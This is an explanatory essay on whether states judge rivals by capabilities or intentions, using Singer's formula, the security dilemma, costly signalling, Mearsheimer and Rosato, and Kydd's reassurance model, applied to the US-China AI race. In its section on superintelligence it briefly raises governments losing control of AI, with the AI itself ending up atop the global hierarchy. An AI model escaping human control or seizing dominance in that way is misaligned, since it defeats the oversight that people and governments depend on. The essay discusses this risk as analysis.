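# Capabilities versus intentions in how states assess rival AI programs

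## What it means to judge a rival by capabilities or by intentions

To judge how dangerous another state is, a government estimates what that state can do, based on its soldiers, missiles, factories and, lately, computers, and what it plans to do with them. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about which estimate should count for more and which one governments actually rely on.

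Underestimating or overestimating the threat from a rival can be ruinous. Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, an archival study of how American and British officials read their adversaries, remarks that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British leaders had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's plans in the 1930s. The opposite mistake is to arm against a state that wanted only to be safe, and so turn it into an enemy.

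Judging a rival's capabilities and intentions is an old problem, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a hard case of it. The United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems, and much of the work goes on inside private companies, where foreign governments see little of it. If neither government can measure the other's AI or verify its aims, each will need some other basis for its judgment.

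### Capability, intention and motive

A state's *capability* is what it can do with the means it has or will soon have. A half-built aircraft carrier counts, but less than a finished one.

An *intention* is a plan, especially one to change the existing distribution of power or territory or to leave it alone. Sebastian Rosato uses a narrower definition in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), counting only plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Yarhi-Milo includes all of an adversary's foreign policy plans that bear on the status quo. The wider definition suits AI better, since a state could plan to overturn the balance of power through technology without planning to use force.

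Yarhi-Milo sorts states by intention into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo powers. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power beyond their borders, and status quo powers want only to keep their relative position. Opportunistic states would welcome a shift in their favor but do not actively seek one, and they hold back while they expect heavy losses. They make capability and intention hard to separate, because their plans depend on what they can do without being stopped or punished.

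A *motive* is the reason behind an intention. Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, divides the motives for expansion into security and greed, and avoids the terms "expansionist" and "aggressive" because they blur the two. A government can know a rival's motive without knowing its intention, because a state that seeks only security may pursue it peacefully, as Rosato points out, or may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. The motive still matters to a government wondering whether reassurance would help, since reassurance can calm a frightened state but gives a greedy one no reason to stop expanding.

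Intentions can also change. Even if Washington could read every plan in Beijing today, it would not know what Beijing will intend in 2035. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that leaders committed to the status quo cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to stay committed. Rosato thinks this problem is much greater than the difficulty of reading present intentions. He includes technological innovation among the things that lead great powers to revise their plans, which means that a new capability can change its owner's intentions.

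### Singer's formula

The best-known way of combining the two estimates comes from the political scientist J. David Singer. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces a rule of thumb common among defense analysts to an article that Singer published in 1958:

*Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent*

For example, an analyst could score a rival's capability and intent from 0 to 1 each. A capability of 1 means the rival could do the worst harm imaginable, and an intent of 0.5 means there is a 50% chance that it plans to do harm.

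| Estimated capability | Estimated intent | Perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, halving either one halves the threat, and if either is close to zero the threat nearly disappears, however large the other is. If the scores were added, a friendly state with a huge arsenal would still look fairly dangerous. Multiplying them also makes the effect of a build-up depend on intent. If a rival's capability rises by 0.1, the threat rises by 0.09 when its intent is 0.9, but by only 0.002 when its intent is 0.02. This is roughly why American planners do not worry about British nuclear submarines.

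The same arithmetic shows that uncertainty about a rival's intent matters more as the rival grows stronger. Suppose an analyst can say only that the intent lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If the rival is weak, with a capability of 0.1, the threat is between 0.01 and 0.09, and the analyst can tolerate the uncertainty. If the rival is strong, with a capability of 0.8, the threat is between 0.08 and 0.72. An analyst can avoid estimating intent by making the *worst-case assumption*, which means planning as if the rival will use whatever power it has. In Singer's terms, the analyst sets intent at 1, so the threat equals the capability.

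Singer was writing about disarmament. According to Greenhough, Singer proposed that states transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations, which would have reduced the capability factor. States did not do this, and in Greenhough's account the Cold War threat fell to zero because the Soviet Union's collapse ended the intent. But Russia kept the missiles, and a threat that is low only because intent is low can return as soon as a government changes its mind.

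A weakness of the formula is that it treats the two estimates as separate, as if an analyst could make one without considering the other.

### The security dilemma, costly signals and cheap talk

Two states that want only to be safe can still become enemies. Jervis explains this through the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety often make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but a navy strong enough to keep a country's shipping lanes open can also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring British forces any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain,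 but the British tended to overlook that their own fleet threatened German colonies and trade, whether or not they meant it to.

A state in this position might try to prove that it means no harm. For that it needs a *costly signal*, an action that a hostile state would be less willing to take than a benign one. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, explains the logic for threats: a resolved actor can set itself apart by doing something that an irresolute one would find too costly. Reassurance works the same way. A state that plans to invade its neighbor gives up much more by scrapping its tanks than a state with no such plan. An observer learns nothing from an action that requires the same sacrifice from both kinds of state, however large that sacrifice is. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs,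 which they bear immediately, as when they mobilize troops. Or they can tie their own hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for instance through the anger of voters at home. In AI policy, *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the term to pledges whose makers would face political, reputational or monetary losses for backing down.

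*Cheap talk* is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that such statements can still be informative. They imagine a firm that has a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and an applicant who alone knows how able she is. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the better-paid demanding job regardless, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. If she would like to exaggerate only a little, her claim can still give the firm a rough idea of her ability.

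That middle case is useful for thinking about a *declared intention*, an aim stated in a speech, plan, pledge or treaty. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Xi Jinping as saying that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" of AI. A Chinese leader who feared losing control of AI would say this, but so would one who hoped the Americans would slow down while Chinese companies caught up, and we can't tell from the sentence alone which motive lies behind it. Still, both governments would suffer if AI escaped human control, so Xi's interests partly overlap with those of his American listeners, and it would be rash to dismiss his words as empty.

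### What states ought to go by and what they do go by

Arguments about capabilities and intentions often confuse the evidence about a rival that a government ought to use with the evidence it does use. Yoder and Haynes (2020) summarize a long dispute between offensive realists, who expect great powers to compete for as much power as they can get, and their opponents. Offensive realists hold that states are "compelled" to make worst-case assumptions. Their opponents reply that a benign state should always be able to find a signal that sacrifices enough to be credible without being too risky to send. "Compelled" can mean that prudence requires governments to make worst-case assumptions, or that governments in fact make them. The first claim can be argued from risks and incentives, but the second needs evidence from archives, interviews or experiments.

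Glaser distinguishes capabilities from intentions in a footnote. Jervis had noted that states often cannot infer motives from another state's forces and therefore tend to assume the worst. Glaser calls this judgment logically flawed, though he does not deny that it would create hostility. He argues that a state's assessment should not change without additional information, and that a state that assumes the worst whenever it is unsure can adopt policies that are too provocative.

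A record of what governments did also doesn't show who was right. Yarhi-Milo finds that leaders and intelligence agencies attend to different evidence, but she expressly leaves aside whether either read the adversary correctly. To answer that, she would first have had to establish what the leaders of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union actually believed their own intentions to be.

### When capability is itself the evidence

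A government can also infer a rival's intentions from its capabilities. Yarhi-Milo calls this the capabilities thesis and describes two ways officials might do it. In the first, they assume the worst and judge how aggressive the rival will be by how powerful it is. In the second, they read changes in the rival's forces as costly signals, taking an unexpected build-up as a sign of hostile plans and a cut as a sign of benign ones.

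A build-up is evidence that a rival plans to expand only to the extent that expansionist states are more likely to build up than states that want only safety. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival plans to expand at 0.3. If an expansionist state would build up its forces with probability 0.9, and a state that wants only safety would do so with probability 0.6, then a build-up raises the estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39. If both would build up with probability 0.9, the estimate stays at 0.3. The security dilemma makes this second case common, because states that fear attack also arm.

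Capability and intent are no longer separate terms in Singer's formula when an analyst treats a build-up as evidence of intent. If the rival's capability doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 and intent stays at 0.3, the perceived threat doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. If the analyst also raises intent to 0.39 because of the build-up, the threat reaches about 0.31. A government that reasons like this may sincerely say that it is worried about its rival's intentions when nearly all of its evidence concerns the rival's capabilities.

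### The rivalry in AI

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) treats the United States and China as the leading AI powers, and that remains true in December 2026. The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These trail the leading American models by some months. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so a ranking of public models understates the capabilities that already exist.

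Rival AI programs are hard to judge in large part because the models are commercial products. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in an enemy's software. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which occupies a narrow niche and needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military uses of AI are deeply intertwined and often functionally identical. Military demand still leaves some traces. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, examines China's rapid push to bring AI into its military modernization. A CSET report draws on thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. Such documents show what an army wants to buy, but they are a much poorer guide to what the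 country's best general-purpose model could do if the army had access to it.

The speed of AI progress makes a rival's capabilities even harder to judge. A navy takes years to build, and satellites can watch the shipyards. An AI developer can gain a good deal without any visible change to its buildings by finding a better training method, which raises its *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability it gets from a given amount of computing power. *Automated AI research*, the use of AI systems to develop better ones, could shorten the intervals between such gains, because each improved system would help to find the next improvement. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Nobody knows how far this feedback loop will go, but if it moves fast, an estimate of a rival's strength could be badly out of date within months, with no sign visible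 from outside.

Both of Singer's factors are then in doubt. If a rival's capability might be anything from 0.3 to 0.9 and its intent anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the threat lies between 0.03 and 0.81, a range too wide to guide any policy. Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty, more than the power of a finished system, is the main source of danger in the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Governments act on their estimates even when those estimates are wrong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) acknowledge that powerful AI may never enable the United States to shift the balance of power dramatically in its favor, but they warn that the risk of extreme preventive action against the United States may still rise if its adversaries come to believe that AI will do so.

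## The case for judging by capabilities

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has made the best-known argument for judging rivals by their capabilities. He thinks that governments can't reliably read each other's intentions, and that a government that trusts its guess may not survive if the guess is wrong. He accepts that intentions matter. In *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), he told Ken Booth, Nicholas Wheeler and Michael Williams that states content with the status quo could live together in peace if their governments could read each other's intentions reliably.

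### From uncertainty to the worst case

Mearsheimer builds his theory on five premises:

1. No authority stands above states. Realists call this *anarchy*, by which they mean the lack of a world government, not disorder.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack the others.
3. No state can be certain of another state's intentions.
4. States want above all to survive.
5. States are rational, in the sense that they choose sensible strategies for surviving, though they sometimes miscalculate.

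Nothing on this list implies that any state is aggressive. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, allows that a state may be reliably benign, but argues that its neighbors can never be sure of it. The trouble comes from combining the premises. Suppose that one country has an army large enough to conquer another. It is probably peaceful, but its neighbor can't rule out an attack. If the neighbor trusts it and is wrong, there is nobody to call for help, which Mearsheimer calls the "911 problem". The neighbor could lose its independence, and with it any chance to correct the mistake. So it prepares for an attack, and because strength is the best protection, it looks for chances to become the stronger of the two. The first country reasons the same way, so the two compete for power even if both want only to be left alone.

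Mearsheimer's argument depends mainly on the premise that states are uncertain about each other's intentions. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) shaped modern realism, had tried to derive competition from just anarchy and the wish to survive. In the second part of *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer objects that states that wanted only to survive, and knew this about each other, would have no reason to be afraid. He accepts that anyone who showed that states can communicate their intentions would deal his own theory a "mortal blow".

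Mearsheimer argues in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014) that capabilities are easier to judge than intentions because they consist largely of material objects, which a rival can see and count, while intentions are inside leaders' heads. Intentions can also change with a new leader, whereas a fleet usually outlasts the government that ordered it.

When interviewers said that the last step of his argument jumps from uncertainty to the conclusion that aggressive behavior is rational, Mearsheimer replied that this is precisely what he argues. A small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for the worst, but only if the preparations do not make the worst much more likely. Suppose that arming uses 10 units of a state's resources and that the state would lose 1,000 if it were conquered. If arming removes a 2% chance of conquest, it saves 20 units on average and is worthwhile, even though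 the rival is 98% likely to be harmless. But if arming also frightens a peaceful rival into arming, and this adds a 1% chance of an equally ruinous war, the expected loss from arming rises to 20 units and cancels the gain.

Mearsheimer concedes that states sometimes miss opportunities for peace in this way, but he doubts that they can do much about it, because the signals that would reassure a rival are too dangerous to send. In the last decade of the Cold War, some European security experts wanted NATO to adopt a "defensive defense", with forces too immobile to invade anyone. Giving up the ability to attack would have been a credible signal, but he says such forces could not have stopped a Soviet offensive. NATO never seriously pursued the idea. Mearsheimer also argues that even a perfectly convincing signal would become outdated. If peaceful leaders prove their intentions today but aggressive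 ones replace them in ten years, neighbors who relaxed will have missed ten years of chances to grow stronger.

A government that assumes the worst about a rival knows what to guard against, but it still has to weigh the downsides of each response and is not committed to attacking. The interviewers suggested that, by Mearsheimer's logic, the 2003 invasion of Iraq was justified, since nobody could know what would become of Iraqi nuclear weapons 10 or 15 years later. Mearsheimer, who had opposed the war, answered that he had compared the downsides, and that containing even a nuclear-armed Iraq looked far better than a preventive war.

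### Rosato's argument from access

Sebastian Rosato comes to a similar conclusion. In his Belfer Center brief, he considers each source that might give a government good evidence of a rival's intentions and rejects them all.

A state's plans would be the most direct evidence of its intentions, but very few people know them. Rosato writes that even in an open democracy like the United States, a handful of officials keep any plans to use force against a major rival secret. They face little pressure to reveal the plans and can lie if asked. An outsider can't correct for the lying by assuming that every state pretends to be more peaceful than it is. An aggressor may want to look peaceful so that its victims relax, while a peaceful state may want to look dangerous to keep predators away, so either might give a mild speech or a harsh one.

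Rosato doubts that it helps much to look instead at what sort of state a rival is. Historians with access to the archives of Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union still disagree about whether those states wanted security or domination, so an analyst without archives is unlikely to do better. He also considers shared ideology a poor guide, because Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. This example is weaker than he makes it sound, since the German chancellor answered to the Kaiser and not to parliament, and many people would not call such a state liberal. Rosato also rejects the idea that peace-loving voters restrain democratic leaders, because leaders can use their authority in security matters and their greater knowledge of foreign threats to win the public over.

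Rosato argues that membership in international institutions is no better as evidence of a state's intentions, because bodies such as the League of Nations and the United Nations have neither required states to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties against those that break the rules. That claim is too strong for the United Nations, whose Charter requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force. But the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any measure against themselves, so a great power gives up little by signing.

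Most people would first look to a state's past conduct to judge its intentions. Rosato grants that past conduct can be informative, but only if the state still has the same leader with the same goals, in the same circumstances at home and abroad. These demanding conditions suit his aim of showing that governments cannot be *confident* about intentions, but an analyst who wants only to improve an estimate can settle for less. If a state has invaded three of its neighbors in 20 years, the fourth has good reason to worry, even if the invader has a new president. Rosato's argument therefore works better against claims of certainty than against informed guesses, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, reject his standard as too high.

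### Two friendships reconsidered

In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato examines five historical pairs of great powers that other scholars cite as examples of mutual trust. He argues that even these powers were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security as a result. If trust was missing in the friendliest cases, it is unlikely to exist between other great powers.

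One pair is Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906, a period historians call the great rapprochement. Rosato follows what British and American decision makers thought of each other through five episodes: a crisis over Venezuela, the Spanish-American War, negotiations over a canal across Central America, a dispute over the border between Canada and Alaska, and relations in the Far East. By the end of these years, Britain had accepted a canal under American control and withdrawn most of its naval strength from the Western Hemisphere. It may have done so because it trusted the United States, or because it feared Germany more and could no longer afford to match the Americans in their own waters. The withdrawal fits both explanations, so Rosato has to rely on what officials wrote and said at the time.

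Private doubts support the capabilities view only if they also drove policy. Officials are expected to consider unpleasant possibilities, and nearly any foreign ministry will have produced some suspicious memos about a friendly country. Rosato says the doubts did drive policy, since the two states competed for security. But they competed much less than Britain and Germany did in the same years, and if uncertainty about intentions was acute everywhere, it can't explain that difference.

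Another pair is the United States and the Soviet Union between 1985 and 1990. Mearsheimer argued in *Conversations in International Relations* that capabilities mattered far more than intentions in this case. The Soviet empire in Eastern Europe collapsed, followed by the Soviet Union itself, and in his view the West relaxed because its rival had become too weak to be dangerous. He was responding to the standard view, raised by his interviewers, that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, saw that his country's forces frightened the West, cut back those most useful for a surprise attack, and gradually convinced Western governments that he meant no harm.

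The dates make this hard to accept as the whole explanation. In May 1988, when a reporter in Moscow asked Ronald Reagan whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he said no, and that he had been talking about another time. The communist governments of Eastern Europe did not fall until the autumn of 1989, and the Soviet Union lasted until December 1991. The Soviet economy was already in bad shape in 1988, so a realist can say that Reagan saw the decline coming. But the Soviet nuclear arsenal was still enormous, and an observer who judged strictly by Soviet capabilities had little reason to change his mind that spring.

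### What commanders prepare for

Soldiers make a similar argument when they say that a commander should prepare for what the enemy can do rather than what it will probably do. A commander who decides that the enemy intends to attack in the north, and moves everyone there, leaves the south open. An enemy can change its plan of attack overnight, but moving an armored division takes much longer.

The US Army's manual *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019) turns this into a procedure. The staff first study the ground and the enemy's forces and methods, then work out what the enemy could do. At a minimum, they must describe the enemy's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one. The most dangerous course is the worst the enemy is capable of carrying out. To pick the most likely course, the staff must judge what the enemy commander wants and how that commander usually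 fights. Officers following the procedure therefore still consider intentions, but describing both courses keeps them from relying on a single guess.

A commander in the field also differs from a government in peacetime, because the commander already knows that the enemy is hostile and needs to find out only where and how it will attack. A government that borrows the commander's rule assumes that the other state is hostile, though it may need to find out whether that is true. Arming against a neutral country might also turn it into an enemy, whereas a commander who defends a second valley doesn't usually create a new one.

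### British and North Korean weapons

Stephen Walt, a student of Waltz, accepted much of realism but thought that power alone was a bad predictor of whom states fear. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argued that states balance against threats, and that the threat a state poses depends on its total power, its nearness, its offensive forces and how aggressive its intentions appear. Unlike a simple count of power, Walt's theory explains why the states of Western Europe joined the United States, the strongest country in the world after the Second World War, against the weaker Soviet Union.

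Mearsheimer can answer this without appealing to intentions. He thinks large bodies of water make distant great powers very hard to conquer. The Soviet army was in the middle of Germany, while the American army would have had to cross an ocean, so the French and the British had good reason to fear the Soviet Union more, even though it was the weaker state. Three of Walt's four factors concern what a state can do and where, and they may be enough to explain this case. Showing that intentions matter by themselves would require a case in which power and geography predict the wrong threat.

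Constructivists hold that shared ideas and identities, as well as weapons and wealth, shape how states behave. Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, pointed out in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that the United States finds 500 British nuclear weapons less threatening than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. Distance doesn't explain the difference, since British submarines can strike American cities from the Atlantic.

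One realist answer is that friendship depends on the balance of power and can disappear along with it. Mearsheimer argues that the French and Germans stopped seeing each other as potential enemies because American troops in Europe made war between them unthinkable, and that they would start to worry again if the troops left. He says he would accept that his theory was wrong if the Americans went home and little had changed after ten years. German reunification at the end of the Cold War gives his view some support. Mearsheimer notes that Britain and France immediately began to think about the dangers, although all three countries had been close allies for almost 45 years.

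Another answer is that even a friendly state's weapons pose a risk that a government would rather avoid. Mearsheimer said in the 2006 interview that, as an American, his ideal world would be one where only the United States had nuclear weapons, and that he would take away every other state's without hesitation if it were easy. That would include Britain's. He could also say that Britain is no longer a great power and that his theory is about great powers.

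I don't think these answers refute Wendt's point, even if Britain could turn hostile in 30 years and Americans would be a little safer without British missiles. American governments have put a great deal of effort into countering North Korea's few weapons, but they have helped Britain maintain its own, leasing it the missiles for its submarines. A government that ranked threats by capability would have done the reverse.

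*Identifying intentions* (Rostoks, 2017) offers similar support from a small state, based on interviews with ten senior Latvian decision-makers about how they judged Russia. They regarded Russian military capabilities as crucial evidence of what Russia might do, but they also looked at its illiberal political system, its government's ability to manipulate opinion at home, and its recent breaches of international rules. Latvia had let its defense spending fall after joining NATO in 2004, while Russia was modernizing its army. A realist would explain this by saying that Latvia could call on its NATO allies for help. The sample is small, and Latvia is an unusual case because Russia will always be far stronger. When a rival's superiority never changes, officials can't use it to judge whether this year is more dangerous than last year, so they have to look for other signs.

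Capabilities are also harder to measure than Mearsheimer suggests. Rostoks cites William Wohlforth's research on the trouble the United States and the Soviet Union had measuring the balance of power between them. Rostoks also cites research by Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder on how European powers misjudged, before each world war, whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The European powers could count each other's divisions well enough, but they misjudged how those divisions would perform in a war.

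In *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, Slenzok (2025) argues that three of the theory's premises (uncertainty about intentions, the primacy of survival and the rationality of leaders) are each either untenable or insufficient, depending on the interpretation. If uncertainty means only that no state can be completely sure of another's plans, the premise is true but doesn't justify much fear, since it applies even between Britain and the United States. The premise would justify a lot of fear if it meant that governments know almost nothing about each other's plans, but the relationship between those two countries suggests that this is false.

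### The argument applied to AI

Mearsheimer thinks the oceans prevent any country from dominating the whole world, so the most a great power can hope for is to dominate its own region. Some writers on AI think that *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, could remove that limit. Maurizio Tinnirello made the connection in a 2019 chapter on offensive realism, AI and global hegemony. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws on Tinnirello for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy.

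This would make the argument for assuming the worst much stronger. In an ordinary arms race, a state that falls behind can find allies or catch up later. It may lose that chance if a rival gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that the rival can impose its will on everyone else and keep that position. If the possible loss in the arithmetic above rises from 1,000 units to 100,000, a 0.02% chance of disaster justifies as much spending as a 2% chance did before. The rival's present aims would also offer little comfort, since its future leaders would inherit the advantage. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja therefore argue that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence, and Hendrycks has proposed, with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that states deter one another from building it.

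But AI undermines the practical advice to judge by capabilities. Mearsheimer recommends doing so because governments can see and count capabilities, whereas AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They expect governments to disagree about how AI has changed the balance of power, so two states could go to war, each believing it would probably win. A government that wants to be safe but can't measure its rival's AI has to assume the worst about the rival's capabilities as well as its intentions. It would then be arming against a partly imaginary threat, which could easily do more harm than good.

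Superintelligence also gives reason to doubt that more power makes a state safer. Rendall and colleagues warn that competing governments may neglect safety and lose control of what they build, and that the AI itself could then end up at the top of the hierarchy. That risk would give a state that wants above all to survive a selfish reason to hold back, unless it expected its rival to go ahead anyway. They think the United States should avoid provoking a race, partly because China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. That is a judgment about China's intentions, and their advice would be much harder to follow without it.

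## The case for inferring intentions from costly actions

The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser think that pessimists such as Rosato are wrong to require certainty that a rival is peaceful. In their view, a government only needs to be better informed than it was before, and it can learn something from the risks and sacrifices that the rival accepts. In the mathematical model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

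Waiting for certainty about a rival's intentions is also risky. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, count Glaser and Kydd among the scholars who argue that a very uncertain state may be safer cooperating than competing, because competition is sure to antagonize a rival that might have been harmless.

### What an observer can learn from one step

Take a government that thinks its rival is as likely to be hostile as benign, so that the probability of hostility is 0.5. The rival then pulls its tanks back from the border. The government believes that a benign state would do this with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new probability that the rival is hostile:

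(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

The government may still be wrong about its rival, but it has much better grounds for trust than it did the day before. If the rival had only promised to respect the border, and both kinds of state would make that promise, the probability would have stayed at 0.5.

A hostile state may also pull back its tanks to deceive. If the benefits of deception are large enough that it would do so with probability 0.6, the withdrawal lowers the probability of hostility only to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. This is a particular worry with rising powers, because a state that expects to be much stronger in ten years can behave well until then, whatever it plans to do afterwards.

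| Chance that a benign state takes the step | Chance that a hostile state takes it | Probability of hostility if the rival takes it | Probability of hostility if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | (never happens) |

A rival's failure to take a reassuring step is also evidence about its intentions. If most benign states would have taken that step, a government has some reason to worry about a rival that didn't.

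How far a government should revise its estimate depends on the ratio between the two chances, and its final estimate also depends on its starting one. A very suspicious government that puts the probability that its rival is hostile at 0.9 should lower it to about 0.69 after seeing the more informative withdrawal. It can still reasonably think that its rival is probably hostile, but not as firmly as before.

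### Sinking costs and tying hands

The example assumes that a hostile state is less likely to take the step. Explanations of why usually start with Fearon's two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands. A leader who sinks costs has spent the money whether or not the country fights, so the spending itself does not make fighting more attractive relative to backing down. Observers learn from it because a leader who cared little about the issue would not have spent the money. A leader who ties hands loses nothing at first but would lose more by backing down later. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

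Fearon wrote mainly about threats, which are easier to make credible than reassurances. A state that cares a great deal about an island will spend more to keep it than one that doesn't, so expensive preparations distinguish the two. But a hostile state may want to be trusted as much as a benign one does, because it can then attack an unprepared neighbor. Spending alone is therefore weak evidence of benign intentions, and a state that wants to reassure others has to give up something an attacker would miss more than a benign state would, such as tanks.

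Yoder and Haynes list other actions that scholars have proposed. A state can pass up an easy opportunity to expand, buy mainly defensive weapons, join institutions that constrain it, or spend resources to support existing international rules. Its leaders can also constrain themselves by preaching peace to a domestic audience that would punish them for abandoning it. How well this works depends on the audience's power over the leaders. Voters who can remove a government constrain it more than a party congress whose members the leader appoints.

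### How large should the first step be?

Pessimists answer that a convincing gesture is usually too dangerous to make. If a gesture is safe enough for a benign state to make, a hostile state will usually make it too, so it does not show which kind of state made it. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem" and attribute it to Rosato and to Evan Montgomery.

Kydd's model is meant to show that it does. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or compete, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a rival that cooperates. Yoder and Haynes illustrate this with the following payoffs:

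| Outcome for the state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It competes while the rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the rival competes | −1 | −1 |

A state's trust, *t*, is the probability it assigns to its rival being benign. If the states meet only once, a hostile state always competes. A benign state expects a payoff of 2*t* − (1 − *t*) if it cooperates and *t* if it competes, so cooperation is worthwhile only if *t* is at least 0.5. Two benign states that trust each other less than that will compete even though neither is hostile.

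Kydd adds an earlier round with the same choices but different stakes, multiplying each payoff by a number, α. If α = 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second. The states see what happened in the first round and then play the second for the full stakes. The first round separates the two kinds of state only if two conditions hold.

- A hostile state must prefer to exploit its rival immediately. If it does, it can expect 2α*t*, and nothing later, because the rival now knows what it is. If it pretends to be benign, it can expect *t*(α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α, where the 2 is its reward for betraying the rival in the second round. It drops the pretense when α is at least 2*t*.
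- A benign state must be willing to take the risk. Cooperating gives it *t*(2α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α, and competing gives it α*t*. When *t* is below 0.5, it cooperates as long as α is no more than 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

The upper limit is higher than the lower one for every level of trust above zero. This is the basis for Kydd's claim, in a later book, that states that want only security can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". More distrustful states have to start with something smaller.

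But the range of suitable first steps shrinks quickly as trust falls:

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest stakes that expose a hostile state | Largest stakes that a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

A government that puts the chance of a benign rival at only 10% would need an opening step worth between 20% and 25% of the total stakes. No foreign ministry can measure stakes that finely. The range can also vanish if deception becomes more profitable. Suppose trust is still 10%, but exploiting a trusting rival is worth 3 to a hostile state instead of 2. A hostile state will then keep pretending until the opening step reaches about 27% of the total stakes, but a benign state will not risk more than 25%. A decisive strategic advantage would make deception more profitable in this way, so the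 model is least encouraging in the situation that worries people most about AI.

Yoder and Haynes conclude from Kydd's work that offensive realism is "demonstrably incoherent" as a theory of rational states, since a rational government can't ignore a credible signal and go on assuming the worst. They note that a formal model by Acharya and Ramsay, which seems to support offensive realism, allows states to communicate only through cheap talk. Their criticism is stronger against the claim that states can learn nothing about each other than against the claim that very distrustful states will seldom find a gesture of the right size. A government unsure of the right size should probably err on the small side, because a slightly smaller step still carries some information, whereas a frightened state won't take a larger one.

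### Do people read signals this way?

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random and told each one their own type, benign or hostile, and whether the chance that their partner was benign was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes in the first round ranged from one fifth of those in the second to twice as much. After the first round, the players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

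Cooperative moves were more informative when the first-round stakes were higher, as the model predicts. Benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Players also trusted their partners more after a cooperative move at high stakes than after one at low stakes. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

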